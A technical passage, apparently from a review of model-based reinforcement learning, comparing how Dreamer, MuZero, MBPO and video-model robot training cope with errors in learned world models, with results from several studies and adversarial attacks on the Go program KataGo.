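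Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ Rₜ₊₁ ], with R_T = v_T

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on further imagined rewards and how much on the critic. The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor minimises

L_actor = −Σ [ (Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S) × ln π(aₜ|sₜ) + ηH ]

which makes an action more likely if its return beat the critic's estimate, and less likely if it fell short. S is the spread of returns in the batch, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness, and the small weight η = 0.0003 keeps the agent exploring.

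Meanwhile the agent acts in the real environment by sampling from the actor, and it adds what happens to the buffer.

DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so its effective horizon is about 333 steps, roughly 20 times the length of a rollout. If rewards arrived evenly, the imagined steps would supply less than 5% of the discounted return and the critic's estimate would supply the rest. Short rollouts limit how far errors in the learned dynamics can compound, but they make the agent depend heavily on its critic.

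### Where an error gets in

Suppose the robot has never tried "right" from B, and the dynamics predictor wrongly predicts the code for C. The reward predictor correctly gives 10 for entering C. The imagined return of 10 exceeds the critic's value of 8.1 for B, so the actor shifts towards "right". In the next real episode, the robot pushes against the wall, and the buffer records a sequence in which the image after "right" still shows B. The encoder's code for that image differs from the predicted one, so L_dyn is large at that step.

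The model can also predict the wrong reward even when its dynamics are right. If D looks so much like C on camera that the reward predictor gives 3 for entering D, L_dyn doesn't measure that error. The reward term of L_pred does, once the robot enters D and receives 0. Hafner and colleagues encountered a version of this problem at the start of training, when randomly initialised networks sometimes predicted large rewards and delayed learning. They now initialise the output weights of the reward predictor and the critic to zero.

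An error in the critic is harder to detect because, as in Q-learning, the critic's own estimates are part of its training targets. DreamerV3 therefore also trains the critic on replayed sequences, with a weight of 0.3, using the agent's actual rewards. This check is only partial because the targets still include some value estimates from imagined rollouts.

In all three cases, the evidence against the mistake comes from the step in which the agent acts in the real environment.

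### From PlaNet to DreamerV3

PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, had a similar world model but no actor or critic. The version tested in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) chose each action by comparing 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions and refining them ten times, which takes 120,000 model evaluations. Such a wide search can easily find a plan whose return the model overestimates, but PlaNet replans after every action and stores no policy.

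The original Dreamer replaced the search with an actor and a critic. Spieler and Behnke ran both agents on four simulated control tasks with image input, alongside SAC+AE, a model-free agent that also learns to reconstruct its images. These are average scores over three training runs, with ten test episodes each and a maximum of 1,000:

| Task | PlaNet | Dreamer | SAC+AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 7 | 134 | 7 |
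| Cheetah Run | 535 | 751 | 495 |
| Hopper Hop | 1 | 182 | 86 |
| Walker Run | 228 | 575 | 453 |

Dreamer beat the model-free agent on all four tasks, although there were only three runs and its Acrobot scores varied widely. It also beat PlaNet, but this may be because Dreamer's critic accounts for rewards beyond the end of a rollout and PlaNet does not, rather than because Dreamer exploits its model's errors less.

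DreamerV3 also trains its actor differently from the original Dreamer. The original followed gradients back through the learned model to calculate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted return. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce, an older method that only compares the returns of actions the actor has sampled. A gradient through the model can lead the actor straight towards an error, whereas with Reinforce the actor must first happen to sample actions that exploit it. Once it has, Reinforce rewards those actions just as readily. Learned models can also give poor gradients. On a simple pendulum, Spieler and Behnke found that the variance of their planner's gradients grew much more with the planning horizon in a learned model than in the true simulator.

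### Small gaps and a large one

Dream-MPC is a planner that can be added to Dreamer. It rolls out the actor in the model, makes five slightly different copies of the plan, and adjusts each by one gradient step to raise its predicted return. It then executes the first action of the best plan and replans. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which a single motor must swing a two-link pendulum upright. Over three training runs, with ten episodes per run, they found the differences "quite small" and concluded that the policy may not be exploiting the model.

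The paper gives the short horizon and constant replanning as likely reasons. The weak search probably helps too, since it uses 75 model evaluations per move, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet. Other experiments in the paper penalise plans whose value is uncertain, but this one doesn't, so the penalty can't explain the result.

The measurement is weaker evidence about DreamerV3, which acts without replanning. It also covers only one task, which has a single action dimension and on which the agent averaged only 147 points out of 1,000. Predictions were less reliable when Spieler and Behnke tested TD-MPC2, another agent that plans with a learned model, on a simulated running dog with 38 action dimensions. Its value estimates were too high early in training and too low at the end.

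There is some indirect evidence on whether DreamerV3's actor learns to exploit errors in its world model. Hafner and colleagues varied how many training updates the agent makes for each real step, and performance improved with more updates on both of the tasks they tried. If extra training on the same data mainly taught the actor to exploit the model, performance should have fallen. But the extra updates also train the world model, so the benefit may come from better predictions, and exploitation could still have reduced the gain.

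*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports that after 500,000 steps in AntMaze, a maze task with rare rewards, DreamerV3's average imagined reward was 1.50, while the average in its replay buffer was 0.030. The buffer contains data from older policies, so the gap could reflect changes in the policy as well as errors in the model. The paper is also a single-author preprint with only five training runs. Its result deserves little weight until someone repeats it with both rewards measured on the same policy.

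### Dreamer 4 and a frozen model

DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 100 million steps in the game, or about 1,400 hours of play. Every agent its designers trained there found a diamond. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, instead learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and enters the game only when they test it.

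Dreamer 4 is trained in three phases. It first learns a video model that predicts the next frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It then learns a reward predictor and a policy that imitates the recorded players. Finally, it improves the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, while the video model and reward predictor stay frozen. Errors in their predictions are therefore not corrected during this phase, even if the policy comes to rely on them.

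Several design choices reduce that danger. Imagined rollouts start from recorded situations, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its imitation of human players. Hafner and colleagues gave the policy extra training data from sequences in which players succeeded, but they didn't give this extra data to the video model because they wanted to avoid over-optimistic predictions. The video model also doesn't receive the agent's current task as an input, because it might then learn that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and predict diamonds whatever the policy did.

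The policy update uses only the sign of Rₜ − vₜ. Hafner and colleagues chose this to balance tasks with different reward scales, but it also means that an implausibly high imagined return affects the update no more than one slightly above vₜ.

A person tested the video model by playing inside it and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the large version of Oasis, the best earlier model tested, the player completed only 5. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built, so a policy trained in Oasis to build walls could learn to place a few blocks and wait for the rest to appear.

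For the real test, each of 1,000 episodes lasted up to an hour and began in a random world with an empty inventory. A fixed list of sub-tasks told the agent what to attempt next. The most useful comparison is with the same agent before it trained in imagination:

| Item obtained | Before imagination training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
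| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The agent obtained a diamond in seven of 1,000 episodes, which no earlier agent had done from recorded data alone. The iron pickaxe results are stronger evidence that the training helped, because the numbers are larger. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the model's errors, its success in the real environment should have fallen. Success did fall on a few easy early items, but by at most 1.3 percentage points.

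These figures don't measure the gap between imagined and real success, because the paper gives no success rate inside the video model. The policy could exploit some of the model's errors and still improve overall. The model remembers only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason. A policy might exploit either flaw. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of corrective real play in future work.

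### Robots that practise on false successes

Robot researchers have also begun to train policies inside large video models. The policy is usually a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers first train it to imitate demonstrations, then train it further in the video model with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several rollouts of the same task and reinforces the actions in the better ones. GRPO needs no critic, so any errors that mislead the policy come from the predicted video or the predicted reward.

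Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the video model frozen and try to detect when it has gone wrong. They replay recorded actions in it and compare each predicted clip of eight frames with what really happened. From these comparisons, a separate network learns to give any new clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, without needing the real outcome. During practice, the reward R becomes

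R̂ = (1 − αH) R

In 50 clips that people had labelled, the score correctly ranked a random pair of one hallucinated and one faithful clip about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture did not indicate a faithful clip.

The discount is mild, however. With α = 0.3, the value used for the main simulation results, a completely hallucinated success still earns 70% of the full reward. The discount can also have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in eight appears to succeed on hallucinated frames and the other seven earn nothing, the apparent success gets a score of about 2.5 whether its reward is 1 or 0.7. The discount only changes the ranking when other rollouts in the group also earn rewards.

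In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) correct the video model itself. They found that such models often show a robot succeeding when its gripper has narrowly missed the object, so they train theirs on near misses as well as successes and have it predict the reward along with the video. Without the near misses in training, the share of real-robot clips in which the model showed the right outcome fell from 90% to 54%.

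Even so, their first policy for pushing a cube learned to move in front of the cube, because the model predicted the results of that movement badly. This is model exploitation, since the behaviour did not earn the reward in reality, though Liu and colleagues call it reward hacking. They then ran the policy on the real robot, added its successes and failures to the training data, and trained a new video model. The second policy started again from the imitation stage, so longer training alone doesn't explain its improvement.

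The table gives success rates on real robots. The correction is the hallucination score in HaWMPO and the added robot data in World-VLA-Loop.

| Study and task | Imitation only | Practice without correction | Practice with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: tissue into box | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Chen and colleagues: headphones onto stand | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| Liu and colleagues: cup onto plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
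| Liu and colleagues: cube into dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Chen and colleagues ran 20 trials per task, and their correction added three successes in 40 trials, which could easily be luck. In simulation, the correction raised the average success rate from 60.9% to 63.7%, but slightly lowered it on one of the three groups of tasks. World-VLA-Loop used 30 trials per task, and its second round added eight successes in 60 trials, which could also be luck. The total gain from imitation to the second round, 19 successes in 60 trials, is much harder to attribute to chance.

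Neither study trained a policy by reinforcement learning on the real robot. Liu and colleagues offer a close comparison in simulation, where they could train the same kind of policy with GRPO in either the learned video model or the true simulator. On six tasks, training in the video model raised average success from 83% to 96%. Training in the true simulator, which makes the method model-free, reached about 99%, although that figure averages over more tasks. The video model's errors seem to have lowered success by only a few percentage points on these short tasks. Liu and colleagues left out tasks of more than 300 frames because the predicted video becomes too blurred to judge whether the robot has succeeded.

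## Searching in a learned model: MuZero

Dreamer uses its learned model only during training, whereas MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, also uses its model to plan before every real move. It searches a tree of possible futures inside the model, then trains its policy to imitate the result of the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although AlphaZero has the rules built in and MuZero had to learn them from play. MuZero also beat R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time, on 42 of 57 Atari games.

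### Three functions and one loss

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations so far into a vector, the hidden state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a value v and a policy p, which gives each action a probability. This policy is called the policy prior because the search starts from it. The superscript k counts imagined steps, so k is 0 for s⁰.

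To train the networks, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play, encodes its first observation and applies g for K = 5 steps, using the actions the agent really took. At each step it compares three predictions with their targets:

L = Σₖ [ l_r(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + l_v(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + l_p(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ]

The loss also includes a small penalty on large weights. The reward target u is the reward the agent received. The value target z is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the sum of the next few real rewards plus a later search's value estimate. The policy target π is the share of the search's simulations that went to each move, so the policy loss trains the prior to match these shares. A better prior then improves the next search.

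Unlike Dreamer's loss, MuZero's has no term for reconstructing the image, so a hidden state can contain anything as long as the rewards, values and policies computed from it are correct.

### One simulation

A search is a series of simulations, 800 per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. Each one walks down the tree from the present state, adds one new state at the end and updates the averages along its path. At every state on the way it takes the move with the highest score:

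score(a) = Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average return of earlier simulations that took move a from s, rescaled so that the lowest and highest values in the tree become 0 and 1. An untried move has a Q of 0. P(s,a) is the move's probability under the prior, N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. The factor c is 1.25 + ln[(N(s) + 19,653)/19,652], which stays close to 1.25 in a small search.

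Suppose the robot from the grid stands at B, and the first nine simulations all went down. Their average return is 8, which rescales to 0.8. The prior gives "down" a probability of 0.94 and each other move 0.02. The scores are then

down: 0.8 + 1.25 × 0.94 × 3/10 = 1.15

right: 0 + 1.25 × 0.02 × 3/1 = 0.08

The tenth simulation therefore goes down too. Suppose it then goes right to F and tries "up", which is new to the tree. The dynamics function returns a reward of 10 and a hidden state for C, and the prediction function gives that state a value of 0. Discounted back to B, the return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, which raises the average for "down" from 8 to 8.01. After the last simulation, MuZero samples its real move with probabilities that depend on how often the search took each move.

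### What the model may leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal account of what a model like MuZero's needs to get right. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s,a) + γ v(s′) ]

where the expectation runs over the policy's actions and the resulting next states. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets.

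In the grid, B and D are both worth 8.1 under the best policy. A model that sends the robot from A to D instead of B when it moves right predicts the wrong state. But the update for that move is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 either way, so the model is value equivalent for this one function. For a function that is 1 in D and 0 elsewhere, the update would be 0.9 in the model and 0 in reality, so the equivalence would fail. MuZero's training would expose this mistake within a few steps, because the same later moves have different results from B and D. But the model could permanently omit scenery that never affects reward.

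Adding policies and functions to the sets leaves fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains. With six states and four moves, six independent functions and four suitably different policies are enough to identify it. Smaller sets let a model save its capacity for what matters to the task. Grimm and colleagues prove that a limited network trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible may fail to find a value-equivalent model that it could represent. However, what a model can leave out depends on the task. If the designer later puts a bonus in D, the agent needs distinctions that the original task did not require.

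### Accurate on its own policy

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof from *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a measure of how far the model is from value equivalence. In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, and MuZero trains only on moves it has made, so He, Moerland and colleagues measured how reliable its models were on other moves.

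They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a cart balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land gently, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three tasks were deterministic, which suits MuZero's deterministic dynamics function. For a given sequence of actions, they added up the discounted rewards the model predicted and compared the total with the rewards in the real game. They did not use the value network in this measurement.

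For the agent's own behaviour policy, which had collected the data, the model's error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with the horizon. The longest horizons tested were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, no further than MuZero unrolls its model in training. He et al. then checked every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became more predictable.

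Many unlikely action sequences are bad, and a planner can reject them without a precise estimate of their value. It matters more whether a model can predict that a policy is good before the agent has learned it. To test this, He and colleagues took models saved at one stage of training and used them to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

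Large errors do no harm if the model still ranks the policies correctly, so He and colleagues also ran searches in the models. They replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that a good value network couldn't compensate for the model's errors. They ran each search with MuZero's prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every move the same probability.

| Task | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, MuZero's prior |
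|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to a degree, but far worse than the same search in the true game | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Does not beat the prior alone |

Where search with MuZero's prior did help, the gain was still small next to what the same search achieved in the true game.

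The test is harsher than normal play. In Lunar Lander, the simulations could run up to 128 steps ahead, though the model was trained to predict only ten. When search used the value network, the same agents performed substantially better than their priors throughout training. He et al. note that some of this gain may come from the value network rather than the model.

### The policy prior as a restraint

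The selection formula shows why a uniform prior does so much damage. Suppose the robot's model wrongly predicts that "right" from B enters C. If the prior on "right" is 0.02 and the average for "down" stays at 0.8, the search first tries "right" after about 1,000 simulations. MuZero runs fewer than that per move, so the error does no harm. With a uniform prior, the scores after nine simulations are 0.89 for "down" and 0.94 for each untried move. Within a few more simulations, the search tries "right", the model returns a reward of 10, and most of the remaining simulations then go through the wall.

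He and colleagues found that, in Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps, MuZero's prior kept the search closer to the moves it favoured, and the value errors along the simulated paths were smaller than with a uniform prior. They conclude that the prior speeds up the search and also keeps it where the model is accurate. The moves the prior favours tend to be those the model predicts accurately, because the prior imitates earlier searches, and those searches chose the moves on which the model trained.

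Staying close to the prior also limits how much a search can improve the policy. If someone removed the wall and the model correctly predicted the shortcut, a search that gave the shortcut a prior of 0.02 would still overlook it for about 1,000 simulations. In board games, MuZero adds random noise to the prior while it collects training data, so the search occasionally tries moves it would otherwise neglect. Apart from this, MuZero improves its policy in small steps from its current behavior.

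He et al. also speculate that the model's main contribution may be a more powerful way of representing policies and values, since planning with it improves the policy so little. Their experiments do not test this idea, which also has to be reconciled with how much worse MuZero performs without search.

### When search helps

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested a version of MuZero without search on Ms. Pacman. They kept the same network size and amount of training but replaced MuZero's loss with a Q-learning loss. This model-free agent reached the same final score as R2D2, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a far lower score. The comparison is closely matched, but it covers only one game, and the change removed the learned model, the search and the search-based training targets all at once.

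Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2021) separated some of these contributions in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. Their eight tasks included Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and the control of simulated bodies. The scores below are medians, scaled so that a randomly initialised policy has 0% and the full MuZero has 100%.

| Use of tree search | Score |
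|---|---|
| None (one step of lookahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| To compute the training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose moves in the final test | 100% |

Most of the gain therefore comes from search during training, where it produces better targets and more useful experience. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in the pendulum task Acrobot. A search tree two steps deep was enough for a strong policy in most tasks, and for a reasonable one even in Go and Sokoban.

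In further tests that excluded Go, Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents run up to 625 simulations per move. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual search, possibly because the model's errors compounded. But searching in the true simulator instead of the learned model raised scores by a median of only about two points, so the model was not the main limit on performance in these tasks.

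Planning didn't make the agents generalise well either. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man, then tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations and lowered them sharply beyond that. The true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But even with the true simulator, scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. A true simulator has no errors to exploit, so Hamrick and colleagues attribute this decline to the value and policy networks.

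The value network's errors did even more harm when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which expands every move without using the prior. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five moves, the agent has tried each move once after five simulations and picks the one with the highest value. It did substantially worse than the prior alone. Values are probably least accurate for moves the agent rarely takes, and a search that tries every move will find the ones whose values are too high. The prior therefore protects the planner from errors in the value function as well as in the model.

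### Other losses and later variants

He and colleagues suspected that training the model to predict more, such as the next image, would help it generalise better from little data. Hamrick and colleagues had already trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct its observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of their results did not change.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a reconstruction loss to MuZero's training so they could turn hidden states back into pictures. For Atari they added a consistency loss, which pulls each imagined hidden state towards the encoding of the real observation at that step. The pictures still became less accurate with each imagined step, more so in Atari than in board games. Larger searches improved play in Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout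 and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Changing the weights of the two added losses in Go and Breakout had no clear effect on playing strength.

Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strength to the averaging in its search. In Go, the values of imagined states were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and their average was more accurate than a single estimate. However, they measured this along the moves of recorded games. A search that chooses its own moves favours moves whose values are overestimated, and these errors don't cancel. Averaging alone may therefore protect a planner from model errors less than this result suggests.

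Randomness in the environment causes a different problem. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that MuZero's loss can be lower for a wrong model than for a correct one if the model makes random predictions. Suppose a move leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A correct model also draws one of the two at random, so its prediction is off by 10 half the time, and its average squared error is half of 10², or 50. A wrong model that always predicts a state worth 5 has an average squared error of only 25.

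The loss also distorts the value function. Even when the random model is perfect, the loss compares the value of the state the model sampled with the outcome that followed, which may belong to the other state. This pulls both values towards 5, so the agent can no longer distinguish the good state from the bad one. Voelcker and colleagues correct the model's loss by sampling several predictions and subtracting their variance. In the example, this subtracts 25 from the correct model's error and nothing from the wrong model's, so the wrong model no longer has the lower loss. They recommend training the value function separately with an ordinary loss.

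The original MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics function is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict expected values one step ahead exactly, even in a random environment. Random models nevertheless did better at controlling a simulated dog, even though the simulator is deterministic. A likely reason is that random predictions make it harder for the critic to exploit the model's errors, much as a higher temperature did in the virtual Doom game. On a simulated humanoid, however, a deterministic model did best.

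None of these losses gives the search an estimate of how far to trust the model. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that MuZero is particularly vulnerable offline because it has a single model and no measure of that model's uncertainty. In *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) pass estimates of uncertainty up through the tree and use them to steer the agent towards unfamiliar moves. This helps an agent that can still gather data, but an offline agent would need to be steered away from unfamiliar moves.

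### Exact rules and a faulty value function

Go can be used to test planning without learned dynamics. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, chooses moves with a tree search much like MuZero's, but computes each resulting position from the exact rules. It trains its policy and value networks through self-play.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's networks but had no access to their weights, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of games. It won 82% at one million positions and 72% at ten million, though these last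 two figures come from only 50 games each. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

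KataGo computes exactly which position follows from a move, but its value network can still misjudge that position. A perfect dynamics model therefore does not protect a planner from a faulty value function. The rules don't predict what an opponent will do, and KataGo's search assumes an opponent who plays as it does, so the adversary's odd style helps to explain how the ring forms. But once the ring is in danger, a sound value function would reflect that danger whoever is playing. More search helps because some simulations then reach the capture, where the rules determine the result that the network had misjudged. The policy and value networks still largely direct the search.

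KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. Later versions became almost immune to the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against one of them. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that version when the version examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network does. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

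| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with practice on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each program faced a different adversary with a different amount of training. All four adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. Another adversary exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version searching 512 positions per move.

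After nine rounds of training, KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against, and new attacks worked less well when it searched deeply. One new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, but an attacker who can keep training still succeeds. The adversary that won 42% of its games needed about a quarter of the computing power spent on the defence.

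Tseng and colleagues rule out convolutional networks as the cause because the same attack also beat the transformer. They suspect self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that choose moves as it does and may never learn to evaluate the positions that other opponents can create. This explanation resembles He and colleagues' finding that MuZero's learned model was most accurate for the policy that had generated its data.

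## Adding imagined data to a model-free learner: MBPO against SAC

MBPO (model-based policy optimization) adds short imagined rollouts to SAC, a widely used model-free algorithm. Removing the rollouts leaves SAC, with the same networks and update rule, so any difference in performance comes from the imagined data or from how the agent uses it. MuZero is harder to test this way because its model, search and training targets depend on one another.

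### SAC with a model attached

SAC, from *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), trains an actor and a critic on past transitions from a replay buffer. It aims for high reward and also for random behaviour, which keeps the agent exploring. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the critic's target is

r + γ [ Q(s′,a′) − α ln π(a′|s′) ]

Here a′ is an action drawn from the current policy, and the last term is a bonus for unlikely actions, with weight α.

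*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) adds a learned model to SAC. The agent trains seven neural networks on its real transitions. Each takes a state and an action and predicts a mean and a variance for the next state and the reward. The networks learn from different random samples of the data, so their predictions tend to differ where data is scarce. After each real step, the agent draws 400 states from its buffer and runs the current policy from each one for k imagined steps, using a randomly chosen network for each prediction. It then makes 20 to 40 SAC updates, mostly or entirely on imagined transitions. In a common setting, 95% of each batch is imagined, about 243 of 256 transitions.

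Janner and colleagues call these branched rollouts because they branch off from states the agent has visited in the real environment. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the buffer therefore supplies both the model's training data and the starting states for the rollouts. Every rollout starts in a state from the model's training data, though the action taken there may be new.

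With one-step rollouts (k = 1), each imagined transition combines a real state with a new action and the model's prediction of the outcome, which SAC's buffer alone can't supply.

### How long the rollouts should be

Janner and colleagues derived a bound that shows what a longer rollout gains and costs. Let ε_π measure how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m the model's error on the states the current policy visits. Both are total variation distances. With R as the largest reward, the real return is at least the return of the branched rollouts minus a penalty, which simplifies to

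2R [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

The first term is the penalty for starting from old data and shrinks as k grows. The second is the penalty for relying on the model. One more imagined step reduces the total penalty as long as γᵏ ε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If the model's error is larger than the shift in the policy, the best length is 0, so the agent should not use the model.

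An earlier version of the bound assumed that the model's error grows by 2ε_π as the policy moves. The error then always exceeds the shift, so the bound never justifies using a model. Janner and colleagues justified the more optimistic version with measurements showing that models trained on more data lost less accuracy when the policy moved away from that data.

Very short rollouts worked well. On the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length.

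MBPO learned much faster than SAC on the standard tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Since MBPO also makes many more updates per real step, Janner and colleagues ran SAC on Hopper with equally many updates and no model. This version learned only slightly faster than ordinary SAC, so most of MBPO's advantage on Hopper came from the imagined data.

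The MBPO paper also checked for model exploitation. On Hopper, the policy's returns in the model and in the real task were closely correlated. On the other tasks, the model tended to predict lower returns than the policy earned in the real task, which is reassuring if the only worry is an overly optimistic model.

### A second benchmark

All these tasks come from OpenAI Gym. The DeepMind Control Suite, another standard collection, uses the same physics engine and has many similar robots, but its tasks differ in detail. In Gym's Hopper, the agent earns a bonus for staying upright, and the episode ends if it falls. The Control Suite's hopper has an extra joint, its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and after a fall the episode continues to step 1,000, with no reward unless the robot gets up.

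Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained MBPO on both hoppers, along with SAC and ALM, another agent that learns from imagined rollouts. In Gym, the two model-based agents matched or beat SAC. In the Control Suite, SAC struggled and the model-based agents earned no reward. Voelcker and colleagues then removed the rule that ends Gym episodes after a fall. MBPO got worse, but ALM and SAC did about as well as before, so that rule can't fully explain the difference between the two hoppers.

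Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found the same problem in several tasks besides the hopper. They wrote a faster version of MBPO with one-step rollouts and ran it six times on each of 6 Gym tasks and 15 Control Suite tasks, using the same settings for all of them. In Gym it consistently beat SAC. In the Control Suite it sometimes matched SAC and sometimes learned more slowly, and on some tasks it never improved on a random policy. The paper highlights six such failures, all on tasks where SAC made progress from the start. Its sequel, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2026), first posted in October 2025, lists seven: hopper-stand, hopper-hop, three tasks with a humanoid and two with a four-legged robot.

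The agents learned each task from scratch, so these results show how reliably the method works but don't test how a trained agent copes with change. The agents also may not have been well matched. The text of the first paper gives SAC one update per real step and MBPO 20, but the table of settings lists 20 for both. If SAC made only one update per step, some of MBPO's trouble could come from its extra updates.

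A further test makes that unlikely to be the main cause. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied the share of imagined data in each batch on two of the failing tasks, and the agent's return fell as the share rose. On humanoid-stand, even a small share severely reduced the return.

### What a perfect model did not fix

The obvious suspect was a bad model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured its percentage error as

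100 × ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖

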